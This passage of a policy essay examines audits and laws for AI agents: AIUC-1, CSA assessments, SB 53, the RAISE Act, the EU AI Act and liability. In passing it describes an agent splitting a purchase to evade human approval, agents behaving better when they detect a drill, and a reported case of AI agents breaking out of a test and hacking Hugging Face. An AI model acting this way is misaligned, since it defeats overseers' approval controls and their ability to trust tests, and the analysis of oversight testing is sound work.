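AIUC-1 mostly leaves ordinary security to other frameworks. Bregkou finds that 97 of the 104 AICM objectives AIUC-1 does not cover concern matters such as physical security and business continuity, which AIUC defers to ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. A vendor may therefore need several certificates, which is a heavy burden for a small firm that sells only one agent. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, has AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

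Zeltser warns that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to submit and with which tools and data. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements.

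AIUC writes the requirements, helps companies meet them, runs the tests, authorises the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. By contrast, an accredited ISO certification body is not allowed to consult for the clients it certifies. Schellman works under both arrangements, as it was also the first body that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the scheme with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

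AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it loses money if a certified agent causes damage. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk", since insurers track what goes wrong and can insist on precautions. This argument has some force, because a firm that sells only certificates loses little beyond its reputation when it passes a bad agent, and may not lose that for years.

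The strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself and how many certified companies buy a policy. ElevenLabs announced that it was the first company with an AIUC-1-backed policy for AI voice agents. Its platform runs more than three million of them, for jobs as different as sales and scheduling, so it would be hard to test more than a sample. An insurer also has reason to worry only about harm that somebody can claim for, and it would pay nothing to the stranger who lost a place in a fitness class.

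According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), companies with an AIUC-1 certificate have been able to display the AIUC-1 mark in its STAR Registry since June 2026. The alliance is also one of AIUC-1's technical contributors, so listing the mark there is more a convenience for buyers than an independent endorsement.

### Can an auditor test for loss of oversight?

The CSA is also working on assurance that depends less on questionnaires. Its RiskRubric runs automated attacks on AI models and turns the results into a score out of 100 and a grade from A to F. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) announced that RiskRubric would extend to agents, with a new platform planned for the third quarter of 2026. Deloitte Italy and two other companies would run the first tests, and must disclose when they score their own products.

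A new "Excessive Agency" component, which makes up 16% of the score, measures whether a system stays within its bounds. If the score is a plain weighted average, an agent that failed this component completely but did everything else perfectly would still get 84. Catteddu plans to adjust the scoring to the type of system, which might correct this, but a buyer should still check the component score before the overall grade.

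The Cloud Security Alliance's Catastrophic Risk Annex will extend the AICM to the gravest failures, including uncontrolled behaviour and the loss of human oversight. The philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving funds it, and work began in June 2026, according to the alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*. The alliance argues in *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) that many existing controls are too abstract to validate and too static to capture how a system behaves while it runs. It wants auditors to verify that nobody can bypass human approval, and that kill switches and rollback work under pressure.

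An auditor could run two such tests on the overnight procurement agent, and the company couldn't pass either with a well-written policy alone. First, she asks the agent to buy equipment that costs $18,000, when a person must approve purchases from $10,000, and then withholds approval. If the agent splits the purchase into two orders of $9,000, the approval rule has failed even though the software enforced it correctly. Next, she presses the stop button while 30 payments are in progress and counts how many still go out.

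Passing these tests would still provide only limited assurance. The auditor can test only the ways around approval that she thinks of, and an agent that could distinguish a drill from ordinary work might behave better during the drill. The annex also concerns very rare events, so a few pilots without one would be weak evidence of how likely they are. Even one honest test of the stop button, though, is far better than none.

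The alliance's April timetable has four phases:

| Period | Planned work |
|---|---|
| June to September 2026 | Write controls on limits to autonomy, use of tools and containment; list dangerous scenarios and the evidence an auditor needs |
| October to December 2026 | Work out how to test the controls |
| January to June 2027 | Pilot audits with AI laboratories, other companies and cloud providers; train assessors |
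| July to December 2027 | Public entries in the STAR Registry and a report on the state of such controls |

According to its project page, the alliance will still be writing the controls in 2027. This schedule is looser than the April plan, though both end in December 2027. In its latest statement on the annex, a press release of 5 August, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announces the project and invites experts to join, but includes no controls. The annex has a budget but is still at the planning stage, so nobody can be audited against it yet.

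### How many organisations take part?

Surveys mostly cover what companies do with agents, not which frameworks they follow. In the alliance's survey for Token Security, 82% of enterprises had agents they didn't know about. No audit covers those agents, even if the company is certified. In another alliance survey, few respondents said their agents never exceeded their permissions, and only a fifth of the developers in the academic survey of coding agents logged or audited what their agents did.

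All of these figures are self-reported, and Token Security benefits from a high number because it sells products for managing agents. But respondents have little reason to exaggerate their own failures, and the surveys all suggest that many companies have weak control over their agents.

The registry gives some idea of how many companies submit to a check. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* reported that it held more than 3,400 assessments in May 2026. That figure includes the much older cloud programme, and one company can have several assessments. The AI part is far smaller, if Andesite was right that it was only the third company to reach Level 2. Three companies in the first ten weeks is a decent start for a new scheme, but a tiny share of the companies that sell AI.

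Security Boulevard also finds that companies selling security products for agents are "conspicuously absent" from the registry. Buyers of agent-monitoring tools can't look up how the makers answer the questions that the tools are supposed to help others answer. The article also counts Anthropic and Sierra among the companies in the STAR for AI registry, although neither has published an AI questionnaire there, so a buyer may learn little from a listing.

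### Paperwork or evidence?

Much of this supports the common complaint that audits certify paperwork. A language model grades written answers to a questionnaire, an ISO auditor examines a management system, and a company can satisfy parts of AIUC-1 with documents. A vendor could earn several badges and still sell an agent that makes mistakes such as merging the wrong paint firms. Companies also choose their own auditors, and Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

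The usual reply is that the paperwork is useful because an audit forces a company to create evidence that wouldn't otherwise exist. Before the audit, the vendor of the matching agent may have no list of its agents, no named owner and no log kept longer than a week. If an auditor asks for these every year, it's harder for the vendor to let them lapse. An investigator can then use them after an accident, even if the auditor never understood the agent.

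The reply is right about records, as long as the auditor samples real ones and doesn't just read the policy that requires them. It is weaker on prevention, because an auditor could confirm that the vendor keeps excellent logs of every merger even if one of those mergers sent $18,000 to the wrong account.

Audits are most useful when a customer writes them into a contract. The procurement company could require its vendor to keep the certificate, name the matching agent in the certificate's scope and send each quarterly test result. It could also attach the vendor's published answers to the contract as promises. If the vendor had answered yes to a question about logs and then couldn't produce any, the procurement company could claim breach of contract.

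But the contract would help only those who signed it. The unpaid paint firm probably could not enforce the vendor's promises or even find out about them.

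## When does a voluntary framework gain legal force?

The procurement company can hold its vendor to a published answer about logs if their contract includes that answer as a commitment. A contract is one of six ways a voluntary text can become binding on a company.

| Route | Legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal defence | Texas Business & Commerce Code, § 552.105(e)(2)(D) | In force; Colorado has repealed its version |
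| Duty to publish | California Business and Professions Code, § 22757.12; New York General Business Law, § 1421 | California's is in force; New York's starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Presumption of conformity | EU AI Act, Article 40 | One standard available; the main duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| Contract and public purchasing | The terms of each contract | Binding once both sides sign |
| False claims | US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | In force |
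| Negligence | Case law, summarised in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, § 13 | Apparently untested for AI agents |

### A defence for companies that follow NIST

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, brings a NIST document into state law. A court may not hold a company liable if the company discovered its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

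This is much narrower than a general protection for anyone who follows NIST. The clause doesn't protect a company that follows NIST perfectly but never finds the violation, and it gives the same defence to a company that follows no framework but finds the violation through adversarial testing or a complaint.

Most of the act's prohibitions on companies also depend on intent. For example, a company may not deploy a system with the aim of encouraging suicide or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company whose agent deletes a database by mistake would probably violate none of these rules, so it wouldn't need the defence.

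A company that breaks the rules has 60 days to fix the violation before the state's attorney general can sue. If it doesn't, the penalty ranges from $10,000 for a curable violation to $200,000 for an incurable one, with daily penalties if the violation continues. Courts must presume that the company used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise. The act therefore gives companies little reason to adopt NIST's profile.

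It is unclear which other frameworks qualify. ISO/IEC 42001 is a good candidate because it is internationally recognised and requires risk assessments. A catalogue of security controls such as the AICM is a weaker candidate, because a court might not consider it a framework for managing risk. The defence refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST's revisions will change it without a vote in Texas.

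Colorado went further in 2024, when its AI Act named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 in a defence for companies that discovered and cured their own violations. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a law that repeals and replaces that act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that the new law drops the defences, the duty of reasonable care and the obligation to run a risk-management programme.

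The replacement requires companies to document automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers, and it gives consumers certain rights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it. Compliance guides that recommend NIST or ISO because of the Colorado defence are out of date.

### A duty to publish, and then to comply

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires each of the largest AI developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risks. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the plan to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

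The developer doesn't have to adopt any particular standard. It could probably satisfy this item by explaining that it has considered NIST's framework and uses parts of it. But the law also requires the developer to comply with its published plan, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. A voluntary standard thus becomes binding once a developer commits to it in the plan, which gives a cautious developer a reason to commit to as little as possible.

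New York's RAISE Act is nearly the same as California's law. Section 1421 of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle national and international standards, which leaves less room for vagueness. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer breaks its own plan. California caps its penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

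New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too.

These plans bind very few companies. In New York, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with fewer operations doesn't count as a frontier model, however capable it is. The company that runs the procurement agent would almost certainly fall outside these definitions too.

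The harm also has to be very large. *California SB 53 September 2025* (ETO AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face in July, the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

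New York's definition of a reportable incident might have led to the same answer. Three of its four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed each of those conditions.

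### Will the state laws last?

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes several federal attempts to override state AI laws, none of which was a statute. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to do this.

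A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is a more serious threat to the duty to publish. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. It would leave in place state rules for companies that deploy or use AI and rules on what states buy.

On 19 November one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed that it override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being rewritten along those lines for the Democratic House that takes over in January. For now, companies have to follow the state laws.

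### The EU's presumption of conformity

In the European Union, following a technical standard can give a company a legal advantage. Article 40 of the AI Act concerns harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. If a high-risk AI system conforms to a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though they can rebut this presumption with evidence. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show in some other way that its system complies.

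The Act's main rules on logs and oversight are in three articles:

- Article 12 covers the system's design. The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor how it operates.
- Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context.
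- Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

Article 14 thus links oversight to autonomy, a link that NIST leaves each organisation to make. But it doesn't specify how quickly an agent must stop, and Article 12 doesn't specify how detailed each entry in an agent's log must be. Standards are supposed to supply such details.

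Most of those standards don't exist yet. In July, the European standards bodies published the first, EN 18286, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. Their announcement, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), says it "changes everything". The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission listed it in Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

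Listing EN 18286 changes rather little for agents, because a quality management standard can't establish that a company's agent meets Article 14. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies described the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, but Article 17 contains the duty to have a quality management system. A company that relies on EN 18286 should therefore check which duties the listing covers.

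The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists its publication for 30 May 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked that it accurately reflects the law and listed it. If the logging standard is published on time and its review takes about three months, as it did for EN 18286, companies will have roughly three months between the end of the review and the date the law applies.

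The main rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers delayed the rules partly so that companies would have the standards before the duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

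Many agents will never come under these rules because their tasks, such as ordinary purchasing, aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An agent that controls cloud systems might qualify as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, but the Omnibus is also meant to limit the term "safety component" to systems that could harm people's health and safety or damage property, according to its recitals on EUR-Lex.

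### Why ISO/IEC 42001 isn't enough

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the Commission hasn't listed that standard in the Official Journal. Only a listing would change this, and the EU had good reasons to write its own standard instead.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the presumption of conformity benefits AI systems developed in accordance with the harmonised standards, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation and largely lets it decide which risks are acceptable. Lawmakers have already made some of those decisions in the Act. For example, a provider can't sell a high-risk system that keeps no logs, even if its managers accept the risk.

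The certificate is still useful preparation, because a company that already documents its risks, suppliers and incidents will have less to do when the Act's duties begin.

### Contracts and public purchasing

A buyer can make a voluntary framework binding on a vendor within days by putting it in the contract, whereas legislation takes years. Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, expect the act to affect many New York businesses this way even though it doesn't regulate them directly, because their customers and partners will check how they manage AI risk.

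Governments can use the same method on a much larger scale. The best-known American example, from ordinary cyber security, is DFARS 252.204-7012, a defence contract clause that required contractors handling certain sensitive information to implement NIST's Special Publication 800-171 by the end of 2017. The defence department could impose those rules because it was the customer, though NIST itself had no power to impose them on anybody.

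That publication contained 110 requirements, most of which an assessor could check. NIST's AI framework is much harder to use this way, because a clause requiring a vendor to "align with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" leaves most of the details to the vendor. The buyer would do better to take a few terms from the more specific texts, such as requirements that the vendor record every action the agent takes, keep the records for a year and hand them over within five days of an incident.

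A small buyer may not get such terms, and contracts usually protect only the parties to them. Public purchasers could help with both problems. A health service that buys for hundreds of clinics has more bargaining power than any single clinic, and it could require the vendor to contact patients when an agent's mistake affects their appointments.

### False claims of compliance

A company that has not signed a contract requiring it to follow a voluntary framework can still face legal action for misleading claims that it follows one. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase, even if the company did not intend to deceive.

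The FTC has long applied the law against deceptive business practices to claims about voluntary schemes. It brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States.

False claims to the government about compliance can be expensive. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the defence contractor MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle a whistleblower's case under the False Claims Act. The company had scored its own compliance with NIST Special Publication 800-171 at 104 out of 110. An outside consultant later put the score at minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct its report.

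A similar case about an AI framework would be harder to win. A customer can check the claim "We are certified to ISO/IEC 42001" by looking at the certificate, but "We follow NIST" is difficult to disprove because the framework leaves so much to each company. A court could call that claim false only if the company had done almost nothing to follow the framework, for example if it had never assessed the agent at all. Detailed claims therefore expose a company to more legal risk than vague ones, which is unfortunate because customers learn more from the detailed ones.

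SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly address this by forbidding large developers to make misleading statements about compliance with their own plans. Those plans are usually more specific than NIST's framework, so a false statement is easier to prove. Both laws exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

### Negligence and the standard of care

Someone who has no contract with a company may still be able to sue it for negligence. In general, they must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm that the law compensates. A framework is most useful for deciding what reasonable care would have been.

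American courts treat an industry's customs as evidence of whether someone was careful. Under section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, following a custom is evidence that someone was careful and departing from it is evidence that they weren't, but neither settles the matter.

The 1932 shipping case *The T.J. Hooper* shows that following industry custom isn't always enough to avoid liability. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Their crews had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still found the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and obvious precaution. By the same reasoning, a court could find companies careless for running AI agents without a stop button, even if most of the industry did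 the same.

A framework must also be widely accepted to be strong evidence of custom, and the issuers disagree about agents. Suppose a company lets an agent change access to medical records and someone is harmed. The victim's lawyer would probably cite the six security agencies, which advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The company's lawyer would answer that AWS publishes safeguards for agents with far more freedom, so careful companies must be using such agents. A court may consider any text that helps show what a careful company would have known, including the agencies' advice, even if the company never claimed to follow it.

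The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive compensates individuals for injury and for damage to private property and data, so a business that loses its records can't claim under it.

### One deleted database

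Suppose the software company that hosts appointment records for clinics advertises that it "follows the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001" but has no certificate. It now lets its access-policy agent delete stolen copies of records as well as block accounts. The agent mistakes a Texas clinic's only appointment database for a stolen copy and deletes it. The clinic spends $60,000 rebuilding the records, and a patient whose urgent appointment disappeared becomes seriously ill. Nobody at the software company had assessed the risks of letting the agent delete anything.

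| Who might act | Ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic | Breach of contract | The contract may cap damages or exclude promises made in advertising |
| The clinic | Misrepresentation | It must usually show that it relied on the claim |
| The clinic | Negligence | Many US states restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial |
| The patient | Negligence | She must show that the company owed her a duty and that the delay caused her illness |
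| The FTC or a state attorney general | Deceptive advertising | The clinic may get no money from the case |
| The Texas attorney general, under the AI act | Probably none | The agent's mistake involved no forbidden intent |
| California or New York, under their frontier laws | None against this company | It isn't a large AI developer |

The clinic's best claim is probably for breach of contract, particularly if the contract repeats the advertisement. Following ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk assessments, and the company can't produce one for its agent's most dangerous action. But if the contract limits damages to a year's fees, and those come to $12,000, the clinic could win and still recover $48,000 less than it lost.

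The advertisement also gives the FTC a reasonable case. NIST's framework is flexible, but a company that never considered the risk would struggle to argue that it followed the framework. The FTC would probably seek an order against future false claims. If the clinic's own AI agent had chosen the supplier after reading the advertisement, a court might also have to decide whether the agent's reliance counts as the clinic's.

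The Texas defence for companies that follow NIST never arises, because the state has no violation to pursue under that act. The clinic couldn't use the act's complaints page either, because the act defines a consumer as a Texas resident acting "only in an individual or household context". The patient might qualify as a consumer, but she would have the same difficulty over intent.

Her negligence claim is the most uncertain. Because she was physically injured, the usual restrictions on claims for purely financial loss don't apply. But she has no relationship with the software company, which would argue that the clinic should have kept a list on paper. No court appears to have decided whether NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 sets the standard of care for someone who runs an AI agent. It is also unclear how much a company could reduce its liability by showing that it had followed them. The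 answer may depend on expert witnesses, at least until appeals courts have decided a few cases.

### Should the frameworks stay voluntary?

The best argument for keeping security frameworks voluntary is that issuers can correct them quickly. Singapore published a framework for agents in January 2026 and revised it in May. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its first harmonised standard gained legal effect 26 months later. Colorado passed its AI act in 2024 and replaced it before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. If lawmakers had written detailed rules for agents in 2023, they would probably have based them on how chatbots work.

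A voluntary text can also allow for differences between agents. An approval rule that would have saved the clinic's database would be a nuisance for an agent that clears temporary files. Companies may also be more candid in case studies and self-assessments if a regulator can't immediately use their answers against them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends SB 53 as a compromise between acting too early, which may lock in policies that don't work, and waiting, which may leave people unprotected. The law lets developers design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. This is sensible as long as the government has the staff and information to check. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' risk summaries under SB 53. They know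 the subject well but aren't entirely disinterested.

The Hugging Face break-in shows a weakness in that approach, because a government learns little about incidents that the law doesn't require anyone to report. Ziosi accepts that California will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

Other critics want the law to set the content of the safeguards as well. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results, including minimum safety measures. A New York State Senate bill would similarly require regulations by July 2028 that set minimum standards for frontier developers' plans to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. The bill was still in committee in May.

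The case for mandates seems strongest where an agent can harm people who never chose to deal with it. A customer can refuse to buy an agent that keeps no logs, or demand a lower price, but the patient, the unpaid paint firm and the stranger in the gym queue had no such choice. The company that hurt them loses little by treating them badly. Voluntary disclosure also hasn't reliably produced even basic information, since four of the autonomous agents in the AI Agent Index had no documented way to stop them.

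There is a case for a short list of legal duties that are unlikely to become outdated. An organisation that runs an agent with the power to cause serious harm should keep usable logs, be able to stop the agent, and notify the people it has harmed. Voluntary frameworks could then cover how to do these things, and issuers could revise that advice every few months. The EU has tried roughly this division between law and standards. The main drawback, as its postponed deadlines show, is that companies wait for the details before they comply, and lawmakers wait too. A regulator could reduce that problem by enforcing the simple duties from the start, because a company doesn't need a harmonised standard to know that it should notify people its agent has harmed.
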